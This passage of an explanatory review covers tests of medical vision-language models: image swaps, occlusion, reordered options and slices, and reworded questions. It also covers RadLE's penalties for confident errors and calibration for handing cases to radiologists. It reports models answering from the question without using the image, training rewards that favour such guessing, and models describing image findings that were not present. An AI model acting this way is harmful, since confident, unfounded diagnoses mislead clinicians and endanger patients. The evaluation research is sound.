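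Evaluators can also change details that should not affect the answer, such as the phrasing of the question or the order of the options, and check that the answer stays the same. Both kinds of test are hard to interpret because the same result can have different causes. If the answer stays the same after the scan changes, the model may have ignored both images or misread the second one. If the answer changes after a rewording, the new wording may be the cause, or the model may answer a little differently every time.

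### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems with public weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present, as in "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" The other 696 asked whether a sentence from a radiology report was accurate.

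For each finding question, the researchers kept the wording and replaced the X-ray in two ways. The *same-label swap* used another patient with the same label for that finding, so one patient with pneumonia replaced another. The *opposite-label swap* used a patient with the opposite label. They then took the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray and calculated two rates:

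UAR (unrelated-image answer rate) = share of those answers that stayed the same after the same-label swap

OFR (opposite-label flip rate) = share of those answers that changed after the opposite-label swap

A perfect reader would score 100% on both. A system that always says yes also gets a UAR of 100%, and one that tosses a coin gets an OFR of 50%, so neither rate means much alone. Lotfinia and colleagues combine them into the swap specificity premium:

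SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

The term in brackets is how often answers changed when they should have stayed the same. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 74.3% of its correct answers after the same-label swap, so it changed 25.7%. It changed 48.4% after the opposite-label swap, so its premium is 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7. Always answering yes gives 0 − 0 and flipping a coin gives 50 − 50, so both have a premium of zero.

Five of the eight systems received the X-ray and the question. Two language models received only the question, as controls. The eighth system, a set of simple classifiers built on the RAD-DINO image encoder, one for each finding, received only the X-ray.

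| | Category | Accuracy on all questions | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers (image only) | Uses image | 72.2% (finding questions only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Uses image | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Uses image | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Uses image | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Unstable | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
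| LLaVA-Med-7B | Ignores image | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | Ignores image | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | Ignores image | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The team classified a system as using the image if its premium was clearly above zero, as ignoring the image if none of its correct answers changed, and as unstable otherwise. They set this rule before running the opposite-label swap. Every system fell into the same category on a second collection of X-rays, from Stanford.

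LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question it answered. When the researchers shortened the prompt, it mostly returned nothing, and the few responses counted as "No" came from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". Mistral-Small-4 changed its correct answers about as often when the finding stayed the same (13.6%) as when the finding changed (15.0%). The software may partly explain these results, because the researchers ran LLaVA-Med from a converted copy and Mistral in a compressed version, and compared neither with the original. A hospital that downloaded the same files would still get the same answers.

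Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the systems in the first category kept about half of their correct answers when the finding changed. Those answers did not necessarily come from the words, because the RAD-DINO classifiers, which take no text, kept 40% of theirs. On a yes-or-no question, the opposite label makes the opposite answer correct, so the OFR is the system's accuracy on the new X-rays. A premium above zero is therefore good evidence that a system uses the X-ray, but a low OFR can mean either that the system relied on the words or that it misread the image.

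A changed answer after one patient's scan is swapped for another's does not prove that the model detected the disease. The two patients also differ in other ways, some of them correlated with the disease. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drainage tube, so a model that had learned to detect the tube would also pass the test.

The averages combine findings with very different rates. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the image-using systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%.

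### A score of 91.8% without the X-ray

Of the finding questions, 452 came from a dataset in which radiologists had drawn a box around each finding. Every finding was therefore present, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. The text-only MedGemma-27B scored 91.8% on these questions, 4.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B scored with the X-rays.

MedGemma-27B answered yes to 92.6% of all the finding questions across the datasets, so its answers about these patients did not come from any special insight into their cases. On the other 1,400 questions, where the right answer was yes for 650 and no for 750, it scored 46.4%. Answering no every time would have scored 53.6%.

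To measure how much the X-ray added, the researchers calculated balanced accuracy on the 1,976 questions that depend on it. Gemma-4-26B, the best of the vision-language models with a headline accuracy of 68.8%, scored 63.4% on this measure. The text-only MedGemma scored 53.0%, about ten points lower.

The questions about report sentences are a second example of how the mix of answers distorts a score. The researchers took most of these sentences from a collection of reports with planted errors, and 576 of the 696 contained an error, so "no" was right 83% of the time. Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B beat the text-only MedGemma by about 29 points in plain accuracy but by less than one point in balanced accuracy. Nearly all of their advantage came from answering "no" more often rather than from better detecting errors.

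The audit also shows a weakness in the simpler test of removing the image. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise, and then with a photograph of a cat. The three vision-language models that use the image then answered no to every finding question they answered. Gemma-4-26B often declined, usually with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". A model that always answers no when it has no X-ray to read will score 40% on these 1,852 questions, because no is the right answer to 40% of them. The same model would score higher on a set with more healthy patients. Accuracy without the real image therefore depends partly on the model's default answer. In a swap test, the model always has a real X-ray to read, and a model that gives the same answer every time has a premium of zero, whatever the proportion of yes and no answers in the set.

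### Covering the evidence

Swapping the image changes the whole picture, so to test whether a system used the right part of it, the team blacked out the boxed area in the 452 X-rays with boxes. Gemma-4-26B then changed 29.8% of its correct answers, MedGemma-1.5 changed 33.5% and Qwen3-VL changed 17.5%.

A black rectangle anywhere on an X-ray is unusual and might change a model's answer, so the researchers also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the marked box on the other side of the chest. Gemma-4-26B changed 9.6% of its answers under this control, about 20 percentage points fewer than when the marked region was covered. Qwen3-VL changed 13.5%, only 4 points fewer.

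These low figures do not always mean that a system relies on the wrong part of the image. The RAD-DINO classifiers, which were the most accurate system and used only the image, changed just 6.3% of their correct answers. Two radiologists who saw the same covered X-rays changed 38.4% and 13.3% of theirs. Pneumonia can affect both lungs, and an enlarged heart extends beyond the edges of a rectangle, so an expert can often still answer from what remains visible. The boxes were also imperfect. In a sample of 120, one radiologist judged 58 to be accurate and another judged 47.

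Occlusion works best where the evidence is small and in one place. For diffuse disease, the swap is easier to interpret.

### Confidence, and the comparison with radiologists

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether low confidence could warn a hospital that a model was guessing from the question. They measured confidence as the probability each system assigned to its answer, and compared it between correct answers that changed when they covered the box and those that did not.

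Answers that depended on the box had lower average confidence than the others, at 82.3% against 93.5% for Qwen3-VL and 97.9% against 99.7% for Gemma-4-26B. This is probably partly a selection effect. If a model only slightly favours yes, almost any change to the picture can switch its answer to no, so the answers that changed would tend to be the less confident ones. The comparison rules out using high confidence as a sign that the model relied on the marked evidence, though it does not prove that looking at the image makes a model less confident. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since the systems' average confidence in their wrong answers was between 80.7% and 98.0%.

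Two radiologists also answered 200 of the questions, half with the finding present and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that used the image were about as good as the radiologists at recognising disease, but they answered yes for 40% to 49% of the patients without it. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, who saw the X-rays at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems were given them at 224 by 224. The radiologists agreed with each other on only 81% of the cases, so their answers are an uncertain standard.

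The team also built a set of 80 cases in which the finding was always present. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8% on these. The text-only MedGemma scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med, which answers yes to every question, scored 100%. Someone who saw only this comparison could report that an AI system had beaten three radiologists.

All eight systems have public weights, and most are small. Software extracted the labels from the original reports, and the MedGemma models had trained on X-rays from the same collection. The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the best commercial models are. The swaps are easy to apply to other models because they need only a label for each X-ray and the model's answers. An organisation can run them on a closed model by paying for a few thousand extra requests.

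### Stress tests on exam questions

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested the leading commercial models of the time with a wider range of changes. They mostly used picture quizzes from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short text with one or more images and several possible answers.

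The first test removed the images. On 743 NEJM questions, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.0% to 65.0%. On 1,141 JAMA questions, GPT-5's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. With images, GPT-5's scores on the two quizzes were less than six points apart, but its NEJM score depended much more on the images.

The team limited the second, third and fourth tests to the same 175 NEJM questions, which clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text, because a case history can be enough for a diagnosis. Many of the questions asked only "What is the diagnosis?" and gave five options, so guessing would score 20%.

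| | With image | No image | No image, options reordered | No image, all wrong options replaced | With image, all wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% | 92.6% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 84.0% |

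Four of the five models did much better than chance without the image. GPT-4o, the oldest, scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. For a doctor, declining is the best behaviour in that column, but GPT-4o ranks last for it. The prompt did not make declining easy, since it referred to "the provided image" and told the models to reply only with an option.

The third test changed the order of the options. Without images, GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, and Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on the position of the answers. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop amounts to only ten of 175 questions and o4-mini's score without images did not change. With images, GPT-5 gained 4.6 points, or eight questions, from the same reordering. The researchers suggest that this gain was either chance or a sign that the wrong options distract a model less when it has the picture.

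Replacing the wrong options had a much clearer effect. The team replaced one, two, three and finally all four with options from other questions. GPT-5's score without the image fell at every step, from 37.7% to 33.1%, 29.2%, 24.3% and 20.0%, which is exactly chance. Since the correct answer was on the list throughout, the models must have been using information from the wrong options.

This could plausibly happen in two ways. People who write exam questions choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right one may have the most in common with the rest of the list. The quizzes are also public, so a model may have learned during training which answer goes with a particular set of five options. Replacing the options removes both clues, so the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

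With the image included, the same replacement of wrong options made the questions much easier. GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, although the images and correct diagnoses hadn't changed. A score of 90% on a multiple-choice test may therefore mean only that the wrong options were easy to rule out, and doctors don't have a list of five options when they diagnose a patient.

In one variant, Gu and colleagues replaced a wrong option with "Unknown", which should be the right choice when there is no image. Most models avoided it, treating it as one more wrong answer to eliminate, and this matters more than the change in their accuracy. Without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 45.7% and GPT-5's from 37.7% to 42.9%. The researchers describe the gain as consistent across models, but o3's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 34.3%. Guessing at random among four real options instead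 of five would also raise accuracy by about five points.

### Substituted pictures and invented reasons

The fifth test resembles the opposite-label swap. The team chose 40 NEJM questions and replaced each picture with one that matched a wrong option. For example, they might replace a photograph of dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles, with one of lichen planus, another listed option, which then became the correct answer.

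GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% on the original pictures to 51.7% on the new ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. GPT-4o's rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers take the drops as a sign that models have learned to associate particular pictures with particular answers without really interpreting them.

This explanation is possible because the original pictures had been online for years. But every model except o4-mini, at 37.5%, still scored more than twice what guessing would give on the new pictures, so the models often did follow the new evidence. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution may have changed the difficulty, and the new pictures may have been harder. The team found them through an image search and checked each one by hand, whereas the journal's editors had presumably chosen the originals because they were typical. In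 one published example, the researchers labelled a substituted picture as a cerebral aneurysm, but all five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. Their agreement on the same unexpected answer is a reason to check the picture. A fairer test would compare the new pictures with other unpublished pictures of the *original* diseases, as the same-label swap does.

Finally, the team asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions. This lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers read the explanations by hand and found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image, and early misreadings that later steps reinforced. Some explanations described the image region by region, but the descriptions had no visible connection to the conclusion. The study gives examples of these failures but does not report how often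 they occur.

The researchers also combine the first five tests into one robustness score, which is hard to use because the first two tests conflict. In the first, any loss of accuracy without the image counts as a weakness, while in the second, any accuracy above chance without it does. A model that depended completely on the image, as it should for these questions, would do well on the second test and lose points on the first.

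### What the benchmarks measure

The difference between the NEJM and JAMA results led Gu and colleagues to ask what each medical benchmark tests. They wrote a rubric with ten criteria. Five concern reasoning, such as how many steps a question needs and whether it involves uncertainty, and five concern the image, such as whether the text alone is enough to answer and how much detail the reader has to see. Three certified clinicians rated each benchmark from 1 to 3 on every criterion. Their agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement that works for more than two raters) between 0.67 and 0.90.

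The NEJM questions place high demands on both reasoning and vision. The JAMA questions need a lot of reasoning, but a reader can answer most of them from the text, which fits GPT-5's small loss when the images were removed. VQA-RAD depends on the image but requires little inference. OmniMedVQA, a large collection of medical image questions, places low demands on both reasoning and vision, and GPT-5 scored 87.4% on it, its highest score on the five question-answering benchmarks.

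An average over these benchmarks would be hard to interpret, and progress on one may not carry over to another task. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions, but its chest X-ray reports scored slightly lower on how well their findings matched the radiologist's report (0.140 against 0.153, where 1 is a perfect match). MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, scored 0.273.

### The same scan in a different order

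Gu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give steadier answers. Two later sets of tests include models from 2026, but neither covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use MRI to distinguish glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, from a brain metastasis, which has spread from a cancer elsewhere. The 90 patients were split evenly between the two diagnoses, all of which laboratory tests of tissue had confirmed. The typical patient had two types of MRI scan, each a stack of about 20 images, or slices. One type uses an injected contrast agent that makes the tumour stand out, and the other, called T2, is sensitive to water in the tissue. The models could answer "unsure".

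The researchers gave each model the slices in their normal order and again in reverse. They also reworded the prompt and switched the order in which it named the two diagnoses. None of this changes the evidence, so the diagnosis should stay the same.

| Diagnoses that changed (contrast scan / T2 scan) | Slices reversed | Diagnoses named in the other order | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 5.6% / 8.9% |
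| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 3.3% / 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 19.3% / 27.8% |

MedGemma, the only one of the four with medical training, was by far the least stable. Its diagnosis changed for most patients when the prompt named the two diseases in the other order. GPT-5.4 was much more stable, changing its diagnosis for only five patients (5.6%). But its accuracy was only 72.2% on the contrast scans and 52.2% on the T2 scans, where guessing would score 50%. Conventional classifiers trained on measurements from tumours that experts had outlined reached 78% to 79% on the T2 scans, so those scans do contain useful information.

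Reversing the order of the slices does not mirror any of them, so the tumour stays on the same side of the brain, but GPT-5.4 switched the side it reported in up to 20.5% of the T2 cases. A score based on the diagnosis would miss this error, and a report that names the wrong side looks normal.

Khoramfar and colleagues then removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist reviewed 30 of the reduced scans without knowing the diagnoses and answered "unsure" for all 30. On the reduced contrast scans, MedGemma still named a tumour type for 76.1% of patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 58.9% and GPT-5.4 for 26.7%. When the researchers added an instruction to choose "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5.4's figure fell from 26.7% to 20.0% on the contrast scans and from 10.0% to 2.2% on the T2 scans. The instruction hardly affected its answers on complete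 scans.

### Reworded questions, and how much is noise

*PSF-Med* (2026) tests whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. For example, a model might say no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?", although the two questions mean the same thing. The benchmark pairs each of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with several rewordings, for 92,856 pairs in all. A language model checked the rewordings for equivalence.

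In August 2026 the project's leaderboard, PSF-Med (2026), added results for newer models on the 500 hardest yes-or-no questions from each of three X-ray collections. GPT-5.6 Sol gave different answers within 9.7% of the pairs, Claude Opus 5 within 9.5% with its reasoning mode on and 8.4% with it off, and Kimi K3 within 5.7%. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions.

Models can also give different answers to an identical question. When the project ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same questions and images, its answer changed for 7.5% of the questions from the first collection, 2.0% from the second and 3.0% from the third. With reworded questions, the figures were 11.2%, 2.4% and 5.1%. Variation between runs could therefore account for about two-thirds of the changes that seem due to rewording. The leaderboard has no repeat run for the larger models. The small percentages for GPT-5.4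 on the brain scans may also be partly noise, although the 59% and 68% for MedGemma are far too large for that.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In the third collection, the right answer to all 500 questions was yes. GPT-5 mini gave different answers to only 5.1% of the pairs because it nearly always gave the same wrong answer, saying yes to just 4.2% of the questions.

Stability does not show that a model uses the image either. The project reran the original questions with another patient's X-ray and with no X-ray at all, and marked the answers against the original patient's label. On the second collection, PadChest, the results were:

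| | Answers that changed with rewording | Accuracy with the right X-ray | Accuracy with another patient's X-ray | Accuracy with no X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8% | 87.6% | 71.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning on) | 7.6% | 72.0% | 57.6% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.4% | 80.4% | 73.4% | 83.0% |

GPT-5 mini was the steadiest of the three models. Both it and Claude Opus 5 did at least as well without the X-rays as with them. The 500 questions use only 47 different wordings, so a model that has learned which findings are common can answer many of them correctly without the images.

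The X-ray clearly affected Claude Opus 5's answers, because its accuracy fell by more than 14 points when it received the wrong one. The last column doesn't show this effect because the right X-ray corrected some of the answers the model would have given from the question alone and made about as many correct ones wrong. Without an X-ray, GPT-5.6 Sol answered no to 97% of the questions, and no was the right answer to about 60% of them, so its 62.6% accuracy mostly reflects that default. Its drop from 87.6% with the right X-ray to 71.0% with the wrong one is better evidence that it was reading the images than its larger drop without an X-ray. The drop with the wrong X-ray probably understates the effect, because nearly half of the questions had the same right answer for that X-ray, which came from another patient.

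### Training for accuracy can reduce image use

Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve their models. The model attempts a question, a program compares its final answer with the key, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model found it in the picture or guessed it from the question.

Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes how this training affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. Researchers in the company's open science community compared the original model with two versions trained this way, one on medical text alone and the other on medical images and text. They tested all three on four medical benchmarks, using the right image, a blank image and an image from another question.

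The version trained on images and text was the most accurate, at 58.8%, but the least responsive to the image. When the researchers shuffled the images, it changed 39.8% of its answers, compared with 48.2% for the original model. On VQA-RAD, the share of changed answers fell from 43% to 29%. The version trained only on text reached the same 63% accuracy there and kept 81% of its score when the image was blank.

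A model with low confidence changes its answers more often for any reason. Training usually raises confidence, which alone could explain some of the fall in changed answers from 48.2% to 39.8%. The researchers' second measure is less affected by this problem. They subtracted each version's accuracy with shuffled images from its accuracy with the correct ones, so random changes should largely cancel out. Of the three versions, the one trained on images and text had the smallest gap, 10 points, even though it had the best score.

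The model still described specific visual findings after training, and all three versions did so in 68% to 74% of their responses. In the version trained on images and text, 61% of the answers that came with such a description stayed the same when the researchers changed the image. In one example, the version trained only on text was given a chest X-ray and a question about the liver. It wrote that a chest X-ray is not suitable for assessing the liver, and then that the liver looked normal.

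The experiment covers only one older 7-billion-parameter model, and developers of larger models may use training questions whose answers are harder to guess. But the incentive to answer from the wording does not depend on a model's size.

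## Radiology tests that penalise confident wrong answers

Most benchmarks, like rewards that count only the final answer, give a model no reason to decline to answer when it is unsure. In a hospital, if the model declines, the scan goes to a radiologist, but a confident wrong diagnosis may lead to the wrong treatment.

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a test from the CRASH Lab, a health AI group at Ashoka University in India. The first version measured only accuracy. The second deducts points for confident mistakes, and the most accurate model does not get the highest score.

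### Fifty difficult scans

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test, from September 2025. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case was a single image with one clear diagnosis. The models had to name the disease without a list of options, so they could not get hints from the wrong answers. The researchers kept the cases private so that developers could not train on them.

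An exact diagnosis earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. GPT-5 was the best of the five models at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), o3 (23%), Grok-4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1%). Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high through the API increased its score only from 25% to 26%, while the time per case rose from about 10 seconds to 66 seconds.

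Some of the errors were plain hallucinations. One scan showed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, described multiple cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. On a chest X-ray, it listed signs of over-inflated lungs and then concluded that the X-ray was normal.

The prompt required the models to output only a diagnosis and ruled out "uncertainty statements", so a model that could not identify the disease had no permitted way to indicate this. GPT-5 was right 30% of the time, but a hospital cannot tell from this result whether the model could have flagged the other 70% of its answers as doubtful.

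Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. This was a large improvement on GPT-5, but the comparison with trainees is doubtful. The original paper also breaks the scores down by type of scan, and the trainees got 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. These scores can't average out to the reported 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, they average 56%, and the paper's breakdown by body system gives 55%. If the breakdowns are right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees instead of beating them.

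### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Also in September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing reward models for guessing. They developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*.

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

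This effect appears in scores on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on this test, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

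Their theory also covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the resulting model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. A scan contains evidence of the disease, so the result doesn't predict an error rate for radiology. The argument about scoring still applies to radiology, because it depends only on how many points each response earns.

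It is less clear how much of the models' guessing comes from benchmarks. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers can penalise wrong answers in their own training regardless of how public leaderboards score them.

The researchers tested whether accuracy scores discourage a known remedy. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers differed. Accuracy fell for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the scoring subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the same change raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score per question from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

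### Setting the price of a mistake

Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns zero and a wrong answer costs *L* points. On average, answering is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only when the chance of being right exceeds some threshold *t*, the evaluator sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

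*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three points and 90% requires nine.

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. In an invented test of 200 scans, each correct diagnosis earns 10 points. Model A answers every case and gets 110 right and 90 wrong. Model B answers 120 cases, gets 90 right and 30 wrong, and passes the other 80 to a radiologist. Model A is more accurate over all 200 scans, at 55% against 45%. But if each wrong answer loses 10 points, A scores 1,100 − 900 = 200 and B scores 900 − 300 = 600.

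| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 1,100 | 900 |
| 3⅓ points | 25% | 800 | 800 |
| 10 points | 50% | 200 | 600 |
| 30 points | 75% | −1,600 | 0 |

Models A and B tie when the penalty for an error is a third of the reward for a correct answer. When the penalty is 30 points per error, B is no better than a system that declines every case, and A is much worse.

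A model can only adapt to a penalty it knows about, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tried this on SimpleQA with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of three and nine points, all of them still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

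When the rule was stated, checking two answers against each other improved the score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the researchers used a different method, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never declined, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment tested only models from 2025, and only on text. The researchers note that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that follows a written rule well may still guess too much in everyday use.

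### RadLE 2.0 and its three rankings

The second version of RadLE, released in 2026, has 200 cases. It lets models answer "I don't know" and requires them to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* outlines the scoring rule. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case.

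The CRASH Lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists, and ranked the models in three ways.

| Ranking | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases diagnosed correctly | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Confidence-weighted score | Points after deductions for confident errors | Claude Fable 5 |
| Handover readiness | Reliability of the model's own answers, coverage, and whether it passes on the uncertain cases | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

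On the confidence-weighted ranking, the radiologists scored 988.7 points and Claude Fable 5 scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists but scored no more than 758, so most of their lead over it must come from being more cautious about the cases they got wrong. The open-weight and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab researchers say that declining more of the cases would have raised some models' scores considerably.

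The results don't fully support The Decoder's conclusion that the models still lack any sense of their own limits. If that were true of all of them, their confidence ratings would be useless, and there would be little reason to expect different leaders in the three rankings. Anthropic's models have also improved since Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1% on the first version of the test, although the two versions use different case sets and scoring. The lab plans to keep adding models to the original 16, which came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

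Very different systems can still get the same total score. A model that always claimed full confidence could reach 760 points with 138 right answers and 62 wrong ones, or with 90 right, 14 wrong and the other 96 cases passed to a radiologist. The second system makes less than a quarter as many mistakes but leaves nearly half the cases unanswered. The handover index therefore includes coverage, the share of cases a system answers itself. Without it, a model could look very safe by answering only a few easy cases.

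The confidence scale has a subtler problem, which depends on the points for the middle levels. Suppose a moderately confident answer gains or loses 5 points and a fully confident one gains or loses 10. If a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right, moderate confidence earns one point on average and full confidence earns two. Claiming full confidence would therefore give the highest average score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and the middle levels would serve no purpose.

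A designer can fix this by making the penalty for a wrong low-confidence answer smaller than the reward for a right one. If a low-confidence answer gained 4 points when right and lost 1 when wrong, and a high-confidence answer still gained or lost 10, a model would score best by rating its confidence honestly. It would decline below a 20% chance of being right, give a low-confidence answer between 20% and 60%, and claim high confidence only above 60%.

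### Knowing which answers to hand over

All these rules assume that a model is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Many models are overconfident. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency* (2026) tested four open models on the MIR, the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialist training. Their average confidence was 91% to 99%, but they answered only 62% to 76% of the questions correctly. The systems in the X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues were also overconfident. Overconfidence matters even when a doctor makes the final decision. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a model's confidence can affect how readers work with its suggestions.

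Despite their overconfidence, the models on the Spanish exam could not have gained any marks by declining their least confident answers. The MIR deducts a third of a mark for each error, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%, the rate achieved by random guessing among four options. A test-taker therefore has almost no reason to decline, and the exam cannot reward good judgement about when to do so. MedGemma-27B was better calibrated than the general-purpose Gemma-3-27B but 2.3 points less accurate, and it scored about three marks per 100 questions lower.

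Good calibration is not enough for handover either, because the model also needs to have lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which cases to pass on.

In the invented example, Model B could be Model A with a rule that sends its 80 least confident cases to a radiologist. If A would have got 60 of those 80 wrong, 90 right answers and 30 wrong ones remain, which is B's record. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, and the error rate on answered cases falls from 45% to 25%. If A's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the same rule would remove about 36 wrong answers and 44 right ones. The radiologist would have 80 more scans to read, and the error rate on the rest would still be 45%.

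An evaluator can measure this trade-off by sorting a model's answers from most to least confident and calculating the error rate for the top 90%, the top 80% and so on. A hospital can then see how many scans its radiologists would have to read to bring the error rate down to a level it accepts.

A claim that a model makes fewer errors means little without its coverage, the share of cases it answers. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes chest X-ray classifiers that cut errors by up to a third by declining to judge a finding when their uncertainty is too high. If that figure counts the total number of errors, a classifier that declined a third of its cases at random would do as well. The same problem applies to chatbots. Meta nearly halved the hallucination rate of Muse Spark 1.1, which The Decoder attributes to the model refusing more often. The Decoder also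 reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 has more knowledge than its predecessor but gives more confident wrong answers.

### Answers that change between runs

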